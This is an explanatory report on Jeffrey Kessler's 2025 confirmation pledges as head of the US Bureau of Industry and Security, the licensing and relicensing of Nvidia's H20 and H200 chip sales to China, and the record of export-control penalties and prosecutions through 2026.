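# Jeffrey Kessler's 2025 confirmation pledges on AI chip export controls, and what his bureau did afterward

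## What did Kessler promise the Senate, and in what words?

Jeffrey Kessler, an American trade lawyer, has headed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) since March 2025. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, and licenses their export. These goods include advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Before the Senate confirmed him, Kessler told its Banking Committee how he would run the bureau, first in a prepared statement and oral answers on 27 February 2025, and then in written answers to Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat. He promised a result in a few places, but far more often he promised to look into something.

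### What BIS does, and what its head can decide

Most of the pledges concern export licences and the Entity List. An export licence is BIS's permission to ship a controlled item to a given destination or buyer. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which US goods and technology generally may not go without such a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), which briefs Congress, BIS presumes denial for some listed parties but can still approve licences case by case. Warren could therefore ask in 2025 about any licences still held by Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the list.

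Kessler's post, Under Secretary for Industry and Security, carries less independent power than the title suggests. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) restored the President's legal authority to control these exports, according to another briefing from the Congressional Research Service, and BIS shares the work with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. *DOO 10-16* (2022), the Commerce Department's standing order on the post, defines the Under Secretary's authority under ECRA as delegated. A committee of Commerce and those three departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies are on the Entity List. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a company by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. Commerce, which chairs the committee, can therefore block a removal but cannot add a company by itself.

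The President has authority over all of this. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Warren reminded Kessler that President Trump had ordered BIS in 2019 to approve a licence for selling turbofan engines to a Chinese military-owned company. The Under Secretary does control the bureau's day-to-day work, deciding which cases its agents pursue first, how it organises its staff, and whom they meet.

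### The hearing and the vote

Trump nominated Kessler at the start of February 2025 to replace Alan Estevez, who led BIS under Biden, as Export Compliance Daily's *Trade Lawyer, Former Commerce Official Nominated to Lead BIS* (2025) reported. Kessler was then a partner at the law firm WilmerHale. He had spent two years of Trump's first term as an assistant secretary of commerce, working on anti-dumping duties and trade agreements, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security*.

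Two events in January 2025 made the hearing urgent. The Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models of the time, and the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. On the eve of the hearing, Warren wrote to Kessler that "in light of DeepSeek" the United States had to reinforce its controls on China and clamp down on chip smuggling. She also wanted him to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, which she expected the new administration to review.

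The other event was a case of diversion, in which controlled goods reach a forbidden buyer, often through a front company or a third country. Freifeld (2025) described it for Reuters in *Report of TSMC chips that went to Huawei 'huge concern'*. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's 910B, then seen as the most advanced AI processor mass-produced by a Chinese company. It found a chip made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. US rules essentially bar TSMC from supplying Huawei with chips made using US technology. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a chip designer based in China. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt chip shipments to Chinese customers.

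TSMC itself had told the US government about the discovery, according to Deccan Herald's *Democratic lawmaker takes aim at Biden over TSMC chip in Huawei product*. The company said it obeyed the law and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, which leaves open whether its chips reached Huawei through another customer. It is also unclear how many chips were involved. Press reports at the time said Sophgo had ordered hundreds of thousands, but Warren has since written of "millions" in a letter quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

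Kessler shared the hearing with three other nominees, for posts in economic policy, housing finance and consumer protection. The committee approved him on 6 March, 13 to 11, along party lines. Warren voted against all four nominees, in part because each had "failed to provide meaningful responses" to her questions, according to Roll Call's *Senate Banking backs McKernan's nomination for CFPB director* (2025). The full Senate confirmed Kessler on 13 March, 54 to 45. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan was the only Democrat to vote for him, according to the Congressional Record's *Vote on Kessler Nomination* (2025).

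### The firm commitments

Kessler used his strongest language on enforcement. In his *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler* (2025), he told the senators that BIS "must do much more" and that he would "seek to fully utilize the tools that Congress has given BIS". When senators asked about the TSMC chips, he called the reports "a huge concern" and said, in Freifeld's account, that the bureau should use "the full scope of enforcement and penalty authorities that it has". The law firm Buchanan reported that he also spoke of "muscular enforcement" at the same hearing and wanted BIS to have enough people to carry it out.

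Kessler's written pledge was more careful. The Senate Banking Committee published his replies to Warren, who had asked how he would send a message to would-be violators. He answered that he would "ensure that enforcement is aggressive", but said only that BIS would *consider* imposing penalties to the full extent that ECRA permits, and only "in appropriate cases". That left the size of any fine open. He also gave no target for the number of cases or the sum of penalties by which the committee could later judge whether enforcement was aggressive.

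Kessler gave his plainest answer when Warren asked whether he would ever contemplate taking a company off the Entity List, or loosening the controls on chips and other strategic technologies, "at the behest of President Xi Jinping". He wrote "No." In her letter, Warren cited a precedent from 2018, when Trump restored the Chinese telecoms company ZTE's access to American technology at Xi's request.

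Kessler's "No" is unqualified, but it covers only what he himself would consider at Xi's request. It does not cover a relaxation that the President wants for his own reasons or one that an American chipmaker lobbies for. The wording of the question leaves unclear whether the answer covers a concession in a trade negotiation, which could be seen as a favour to Beijing or as an American decision for which Washington got something in return.

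He also made definite commitments on some points of procedure. He said he would comply with the section of ECRA that lets committee leaders request information on licences, and would treat lobbyists the same whether or not they had given money to the Trump campaign. When Warren asked him to answer her own enquiries fully and promptly, he wrote, "Yes, subject to practical constraints."

### The promises to review or consider

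On nearly every specific rule about China, Kessler undertook to study the question. When the Senate confirmed him, Export Compliance Daily's *Kessler Confirmed to Lead BIS* (2025) summed up his plans as "a host of reviews". The main ones in the written answers are these:

| Subject | What Warren asked | What Kessler undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Front companies of firms on the Entity List | Will he add more of them to the list? | To consider new listings, especially of entities related to listed ones |
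| Subsidiaries and affiliates | Will he look at covering them automatically when BIS lists the parent? | To review how BIS draws up the list and consider ways to make it more effective |
| Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker | Will he revoke their remaining licences? | To review the case and consider a response, "including with respect to existing licenses" |
| Chipmaking equipment | How will he reinforce the controls? | To consider ways to enhance them |
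| CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips | Will he consider putting it on the Entity List? | To review the issue and consider a response |
| Remote access | Should the rules stop a Chinese company from using, on a computer in the US, software it may not import? | To review BIS's work on the risk and consider further steps |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Should export controls restrict the spread of advanced AI chips? | To consider "more effective, less burdensome" ways to address the problem |
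| Staffing | Does BIS need more technical experts and more agents abroad? | To review whether it has enough of each |

Kessler indicated which way he leaned in some of these pledges but not in others. He leaned towards tighter rules on chipmaking equipment. He agreed that the controls mattered, and he credited the first Trump administration's restrictions on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest chip patterns, with slowing China's industry. He leaned the other way on the AI Diffusion Rule, telling Warren that he had "concerns" about it, though he accepted that export controls should keep cutting-edge AI from adversaries. He indicated no preference in the row on affiliates, but BIS took up the idea later in 2025, in a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

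Kessler wrote "I commit" in only one of his replies about export controls, the one on Huawei and SMIC, where he committed to a review. Warren had asked whether the two companies broke US law by using American technology to produce 7-nanometre chips, a generation that US controls were meant to keep out of China's reach. Kessler declined to prejudge "whether any particular company" had done so. That is a reasonable answer from an official who may have to rule on a violation. But David Peters, Trump's nominee to run enforcement under Kessler, answered "Yes" to the same question a few months later, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025). Peters had more reason to avoid prejudging, since he would be more directly involved in any such case.

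BIS can keep a promise to review a policy by doing so internally, without publishing or changing anything, which makes the promise hard to check. There is little to compare with Kessler's words unless he said which direction a policy should take or BIS later issued a rule.

### The commitments he did not give

In several questions, Warren asked Kessler for a date or a number, and he gave neither. She asked him to update the controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing at least once a year. He wrote that BIS must be "nimble" and should review and update them "on a regular basis". She also asked for a report, within 180 days of his confirmation, on the tools and staff BIS needed to catch violators. He replied that he would "welcome the opportunity to consult with the Committee" on the subject. Peters later gave a nearly identical reply, so the wording either already was the department's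 standard response or became it.

She also wanted him to keep a requirement that US companies hold half of their computing infrastructure in the United States. Kessler agreed that policy should encourage companies to build at home, and offered to review the controls. When asked to accept no pay from any company that BIS regulates for four years after leaving office, he pointed out that BIS regulates virtually every industry and promised to follow existing ethics law.

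In both his statement and his written answers, Kessler qualified his support for controls. He wanted BIS to "pursue a balanced approach" and to avoid "unduly burdening or penalizing American companies and workers with overly complex rules". Twice in the written answers he added that controls should not be "unnecessarily broad", basing this on ECRA's statement of policy. These caveats are consistent with a promise to punish smugglers, because he objected to complicated rules, not strict enforcement. But they also give him a justification for loosening any rule that American chipmakers find costly. He left room for tighter controls too. When Warren asked whether there were technologies on which the United States had not used export controls aggressively enough, he answered "Yes" and named none.

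### The H20

In the body of her letter, Warren asked that the government "restrict powerful inference chips like the H20". Inference is the running of a trained AI model, and the H20 is a chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made for China to fall below the export limits then in force. But Warren did not include a question about the H20 in the list at the end of her letter, and Kessler's written answers to her do not mention it. Neither do his prepared statement or the accounts of the hearing by Freifeld and Buchanan. He may still have addressed the chip in an exchange that neither of them reported, or in replies to other senators, so these sources do not establish that he made no pledge on it.

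The closest he came in writing was the principle that export controls should keep "cutting-edge AI technology" away from adversaries. Whether that covers the H20 is debatable. Nvidia had deliberately made the chip weaker than its best products, but Warren argued that a weaker chip can still be powerful at inference. The government later blocked sales of the H20 to China and then allowed them, and either decision could be consistent with what Kessler had written. His "No" on Xi is relevant to the decision to allow sales only if one believes it was made at Xi's request.

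### The staff meeting of March 2025

On 27 March, two weeks after the Senate vote, Kessler spoke to BIS employees in a closed meeting. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties* is based on a recording of it. Kessler went further on enforcement than he had with the senators, saying he wanted "a massive increase in enforcement" as a deterrent. He would give priority to high-value cases, above all those involving companies that illegally diverted controlled technology to China. His superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had also recently called for a "dramatic increase" in export fines. Export Compliance Manager (2025), a trade magazine, printed advice to companies to watch what the department's leaders were stressing, which was then "actions and fines" with a focus on China.

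Kessler told the bureau's staff in a meeting that its size was "not commensurate with the importance of the issues" it handled, and that it needed better information technology. In the same meeting he warned of possible staffing changes. The administration had already pushed out several senior career officials and announced a $20 million cut to the bureau's funding for the 2025 fiscal year. He also told officials to limit their conversations with exporters mostly to pending licence applications, although companies rely on such conversations to learn what the rules require.

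Kessler spoke less favourably about working with allies to his staff than he had to the Senate. His prepared statement had described diplomacy and international cooperation as "an important element of effective export controls" and engagement with partners as "critical". He later told his staff that the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), in which American and European officials had coordinated export controls under Biden, was "like a curse word". He put America's technological lead over China at 18 to 36 months and said, "I'm not going to spend 12 of those months in the TTC". He also thought the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member countries agree on lists of sensitive goods to control, was becoming "less effective and less relevant". That judgement had some basis, since Russia is a member and can veto proposals. He proposed that Washington decide which controls it wanted from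 its allies and then "go and get it", with a plan ready in case they refused.

This departs sharply from his prepared statement, but less so from his written answers. In those, he described diplomacy as only "a first step", to which he would add tariffs and "other forms of pressure" where the stakes justified them. He also defended acting alone in some cases, such as when no foreign supplier offered the same goods or when an American control might spur other countries to copy it. But he did not tell the committee that he meant to give up the formal dialogues.

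Four Democrats objected within days, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations*. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that "bullying partners" while also imposing tariffs on them would fail and would leave the United States with unilateral controls that cost American jobs without constraining China. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said he saw "little thought" given to the coalition-building that keeps advanced technology from adversaries. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey and Representative Grace Meng of New York defended the TTC, and Meng argued that uncoordinated policies open security gaps or needlessly hinder American businesses. Kessler had told his staff that Democrats would be "very supportive" behind closed doors, whatever they said in public. Several Republican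 lawmakers did not respond to Export Compliance Daily's questions about his remarks.

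## How was the sale of Nvidia's H20 to China blocked and then allowed?

In April 2025, less than four weeks after the Senate confirmed Kessler, the US government told Nvidia it would now need a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump said he had demanded a share of the revenue in return. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and very few H20s reached China under the new licences. In December Trump also allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200.

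### How the H20 fitted under the limits

BIS measures an AI chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because the industry conventionally counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Exporters use the number format that gives the highest result. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China.

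The H20 reportedly performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 74 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, about half the main threshold. Nvidia derived the H20 from its H100, which scores about 15,800.

Since October 2023 BIS has also controlled some chips with a TPP below 4,800, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 are controlled if their density is 1.6 or more, and those between 1,600 and 2,400 if it is 3.2 or more. The H20's TPP is 2,368, so the 3.2 threshold applied. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, so these controls did not cover it.

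None of these limits covered memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. When a language model writes an answer, the chip must reread the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) for every new token, or word fragment. Memory bandwidth is therefore often the bottleneck, and the H20 has about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, one user could get at most about 57 tokens a second from an H20 and 48 from an H100. The H20 loses this advantage when a chip serves many users at once, because each read of the weights then involves more arithmetic, which the H20 does more slowly. It is also far slower at training, but Warren had good grounds for calling it a powerful inference chip.

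### The licence requirement of April 2025

The government told Nvidia about the new requirement on 9 April. According to the securities filing that TipRanks quoted, it covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. The TPP limits had not covered either kind of bandwidth. The government said the risk was that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one.

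According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the Chinese internet company Tencent had already equipped a site for training a large AI model with H20s. The institute said this was "very likely in breach" of the limits on chips for supercomputers. If so, part of the problem was a failure to enforce an older rule, and the new requirement made up for it by stopping the chips at the border.

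On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The analyst Richard Windsor said Nvidia would struggle to sell the chips elsewhere because they had only about 14% of the computing throughput of its high-end product, Mobile World Live reported. The eventual charge was $4.5 billion, for surplus stock and purchase commitments, according to Nvidia (2025). The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to TipRanks.

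In its filing, Nvidia named only "the U.S. government" as the source of the order. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter, and a Commerce Department spokesman said at the time that the department was acting on the President's directive to safeguard national and economic security. This suggests that someone above Kessler made the decision and his bureau carried it out, though his advice is not public.

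### The reversal, and whether it was part of a trade deal

Nvidia announced in mid-July that the government had assured it that it would get licences, a few days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. BIS kept the licence requirement, but the administration changed how it meant to use its discretion to grant licences. It therefore needed no new regulation and gave the public no chance to comment.

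Two cabinet members linked the decision to trade talks. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and had agreed in June to resume them. Lutnick told reporters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks with China in Geneva and London. Lutnick also defended the sales on their merits, so the trade deal may not have been the only reason. But if the two men described it correctly, the government had relaxed a national security control partly in exchange for something unrelated to the chip, an exchange that Kessler's written "No" to Warren had not ruled out.

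Former national security officials, several Democrats and at least one Republican objected to the decision, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*.

### The 15% revenue share

BIS began issuing licences in August, shortly after Huang met Trump again. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips in China. He said he had asked Huang for 20% and settled for 15%, and he called the H20 obsolete. His account is the clearest evidence that he made the decision, because he presented the approval as his to give and the payment as a price he had negotiated.

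The legal basis for the payments was weak. ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, and the Constitution bars any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, and that the charge was on sales, not applications. It could also argue that an H20 made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China is not exported from any state. No court settled the matter that summer, and the companies best placed to sue were the ones that wanted the licences. Fortune (2025) reported, however, that Nvidia had warned of possible litigation over the payments.

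Critics also argued on policy grounds that a payment to the Treasury would not make the H20 safer if it endangered national security, and that the government had no security reason to restrict the chip if it posed no such danger. Bessent, however, suggested the arrangement could be a model for other industries.

It is unclear how far the scheme ever took effect. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement", according to an earlier Fortune article (2025).

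### How many H20s China bought

Licences did not immediately lead to sales. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors" that would let outsiders track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. In August, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. By the end of that month, some customers had licences but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Capital Brief reported that she thought the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems eased.

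They did not ease. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for that quarter, which ended in October 2025, and Kress said large orders had never materialised. A 15% share of those sales would be $7.5 million. Nvidia did not give the number of chips, but Reuters had reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 each in 2024. At those prices, $50 million would buy roughly 3,000 to 4,000 chips, and the $4.6 billion that Nvidia sold before the April requirement would be roughly 300,000 to 380,000 chips. The April decision therefore had a much larger effect on China's supply than its reversal did.

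### Would the sales hold Huawei back?

Lutnick gave the administration's main argument in July 2025. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", and stressed that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Most developers write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to Huawei's Ascend chips takes time and money. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to switch, which leaves Huawei with a smaller market and fewer engineers improving its software.

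Kessler had made a related argument to a House subcommittee in June, while the H20 was still blocked. He confirmed a government estimate that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which Lutnick had already made public, and said that most or all would go to companies in China. He warned the members not to take "too much comfort from that fact", since China was investing heavily and "catching up quickly". According to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Kessler described a policy of spreading American AI chips around the world while using export controls to keep American technology out of Huawei's products. He gave a set of deals in the Middle East as an example of spreading the chips. In Zafar's account, he did not suggest selling more of them to China.

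His estimate also supports the critics' case. If Huawei could already sell every chip it made, H20s would not have taken sales from it in 2025 but would have added to China's total computing capacity. By the rough conversion above, Nvidia sold more H20s to China in part of one quarter than the number of Ascends Huawei could make in a year. Counting chips overstates the gap, because Huawei's best Ascend reportedly does about five times as many operations a second as an H20, though its memory is slower. The administration's argument is stronger for later years, when Huawei may have chips to spare and need customers for them.

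It also assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies stay dependent on Nvidia, and the events of August 2025 suggested otherwise. Defenders of the sales could reply that Beijing had learned from the April restriction not to rely on American suppliers. That is plausible, but it would mean that sales reopened too late to restore the old dependence.

### From the H20 to the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The government was to receive 25% this time. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's, and faster memory. Lutnick had defended the H20 sales by saying China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, an argument that was much harder to make for the H200.

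BIS turned the announcement into a rule, effective 15 January 2026. It had previously reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, and would now judge them case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 on TPP and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
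- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States before export.

The rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips shipped to China directly from another country still face a presumption of denial. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first, where the government collects a 25% tariff. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, noted that the tariff applied to chips at the same performance thresholds. An import tariff is easier to defend than the 15% share, because the Constitution forbids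 taxes on exports but not on imports. Someone could still argue that a tariff on goods imported only to be re-exported is effectively an export tax.

Trump made the decision to allow H200 sales, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) described the rule as following his announcement. Kessler publicly defended the rule in a statement that BIS released with it, saying that controls should change with technology and that H200 sales under these conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He may also have pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The sources are anonymous, but their account is the best evidence that Kessler personally helped advance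 the policy.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, complained in remarks published by Blue Virginia that the government now had "a revenue upside" in transferring technology that would weaken its own security. Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing that the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia sold it chips freely. Witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was about to take the lead in AI, but also warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later the committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's bill to restrict chip exports, although the bill had a prominent opponent in the White House, Roll Call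 (2026) reported.

### Why a licensed sale is not an enforcement failure

Kessler's firmest promises to the Senate were about enforcement, so licensing H20 and H200 sales does not by itself break them. A company that ships an H200 to Tencent under a valid licence has broken no rule, and BIS has nothing to punish. Shipping the same chip without a licence is a violation, and BIS's enforcement can be judged by whether it investigated and what penalty it imposed. Both shipments may add the same computing capacity to China, but the decision to license one is a matter of the government's judgement about what China should have.

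Licences create new rules to enforce. A Chinese buyer that lets a company on the Entity List use its H200s would violate the licence conditions, and BIS would have to detect this inside China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleged that Nvidia had asked to supply Chinese companies through "possible chip-smuggling fronts." The committee did not say in its announcement whether BIS had approved those requests. If it had, the fault would lie in how the bureau screened applicants.

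### What reached China in 2026

Kessler told Mast's committee on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Legis1 reported that his testimony was the first official confirmation that shipments had begun, and by then the government had approved about $10 billion in licences for the chip.

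In November, Mast used his powers under ECRA to make the licensing records public. Meeks and Warren had earlier demanded such records from Kessler under the same law, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,000, or about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. The list does not in itself prohibit such sales, but it makes the approvals hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping advanced AI from China's armed forces.

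Beijing again did more than Washington to limit deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in small numbers of H200s in August, under case-by-case import licences. Each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland. James thought the chips had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips already dominated the market.

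On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October. That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion total revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter.

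It is still unclear how many H200s China has. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to import them, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000, each chip would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200 sells for. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

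## Did penalties and prosecutions for export violations increase?

Penalties rose sharply after 2024. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026, Kessler (2026) put BIS's monetary penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. He added that the bureau had already imposed twice the administrative penalties of 2025 in 2026. But a few large cases account for most of this money, and none of the penalties BIS has highlighted was for AI chips. The government has instead pursued AI chip smuggling through criminal prosecutions.

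### What the totals contain

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bring an administrative case itself, which usually ends in a settlement and a civil penalty. If a violation looks deliberate, its agents can also help the Justice Department build a criminal case, in which prosecutors decide on the charges and a court sets the sentence. BIS itself imposed only a third of the $324 million that Kessler described as penalties "imposed by BIS". The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* divides the sum into $108 million of administrative penalties, up from $10 million in 2024, and $216 million of criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, up from $6 million. Indictments rose less steeply, from 112 to 162.

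BIS lists individual cases only for the fiscal year, October 2024 to September 2025, when the two kinds of penalty totalled about $279 million. Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of that. One, nominally worth $174 million, is against Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software. The other has little to do with Kessler's pledge. A court ordered John Walker to forfeit $70 million and fined a company, Hansen Helicopters, $4.9 million in a case that BIS summarises as "Helicopter parts to the Philippines". The charges included aircraft fraud and employing uncertified pilots and mechanics, but no export control violations.

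Comparing 2025 with 2024 also makes the increase look larger. In 2023, BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on the disk-drive maker Seagate for sales to Huawei (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025), nearly three times the administrative total for 2025. The Department of Justice (2026) was wrong to claim, in a joint statement with Commerce, an "eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration", because the increase is that large only relative to 2024.

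Kessler's claim about 2026 is accurate, but it too depends on one case. BIS imposed penalties of $252 million on Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $36 million on the German engineering company Bosch, and $1.5 million on Exyte, whose case involved goods that reached SMIC. Together these are about 2.7 times the 2025 administrative total, but without the Applied Materials penalty they would be about a third of it.

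Many of the violations happened before Kessler arrived. Bosch's sales to Huawei ran from 2020 to 2024, according to Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, said the early 2026 cases resulted from long-term investigations, almost all into goods sent to SMIC, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2020. Kessler's bureau probably inherited much of this work. But it decided how severe the settlements would be, so the size of the penalties is a better test of his pledge than the number of cases.

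### Applied Materials and the legal maximum

Applied Materials stood to lose business when BIS put one of its customers on the Entity List. It moved the assembly and testing of some partly American-made machines to South Korea, and its Korean subsidiary shipped them without a licence. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the company's compliance staff asked whether the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines, a test that customs officials use to decide where an import comes from. They concluded that the machines were Korean and applied the rules that exempt foreign-made goods with little enough American content. But export control law does not use the customs test, and BIS treated the machines as American products, which needed a licence.

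For each violation, ECRA allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The shipments were worth about $126 million, so the maximum was:

2 × $126 million = $252 million

BIS imposed all of it, although Kessler had promised Warren only to consider going that far.

Cadence's penalty was about as severe relative to its sales. The company sold chip-design hardware and software to China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List and used the alias Central South CAD Center. BIS said Cadence had reason to know who the customer was. Cadence admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy in the Justice Department's case. The BIS penalty was $95.3 million and the criminal fine was $78.5 million, but BIS suspended half of its penalty until Cadence paid the fine. Miller & Chevalier put the combined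 total at $140 million, including forfeitures, so the totals in BIS's annual report probably include some money that Cadence won't have to pay.

Dividing each penalty by the value of the sales makes cases of different sizes easier to compare:

| Company | Settled | Value of sales | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
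| GlobalFoundries | November 2024 | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Cadence | July 2025 | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 210% |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch | June 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

Cadence's penalty can exceed 200% of the sales involved because the limit applies to each violation separately, and for small sales the flat $374,000 maximum is higher than twice the sale's value. Five cases are a small sample, and they differ in how deliberate the sales were and how much each company cooperated (Bosch, for instance, reported itself). Still, both earlier penalties were much smaller relative to the sales than any of the three under Kessler, which is better evidence of tougher enforcement than the annual totals.

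Even the maximum penalty may not deter everyone. David Peters, by then head of enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that ECRA's financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Peters (2026) compared them with the limit of about $1.2 million per violation for arms exports. For large sales, the chance of detection matters more than the flat limit. If a company earns a 40% profit on an illegal sale and risks a fine of twice the sale's value, it still comes out ahead on average if it is caught less than one time in five. Criminal cases also carry the threat of prison, which changes that calculation.

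### The prosecutions over AI chips

In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments said that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office. Peters told the subcommittee that the cases include indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over advanced AI chips. The annual report lists no fiscal 2025 convictions involving AI chips, though a court sealed two sentencings. The only sentence it lists for smuggling chipmaking equipment was four months in prison and a $5,000 fine.

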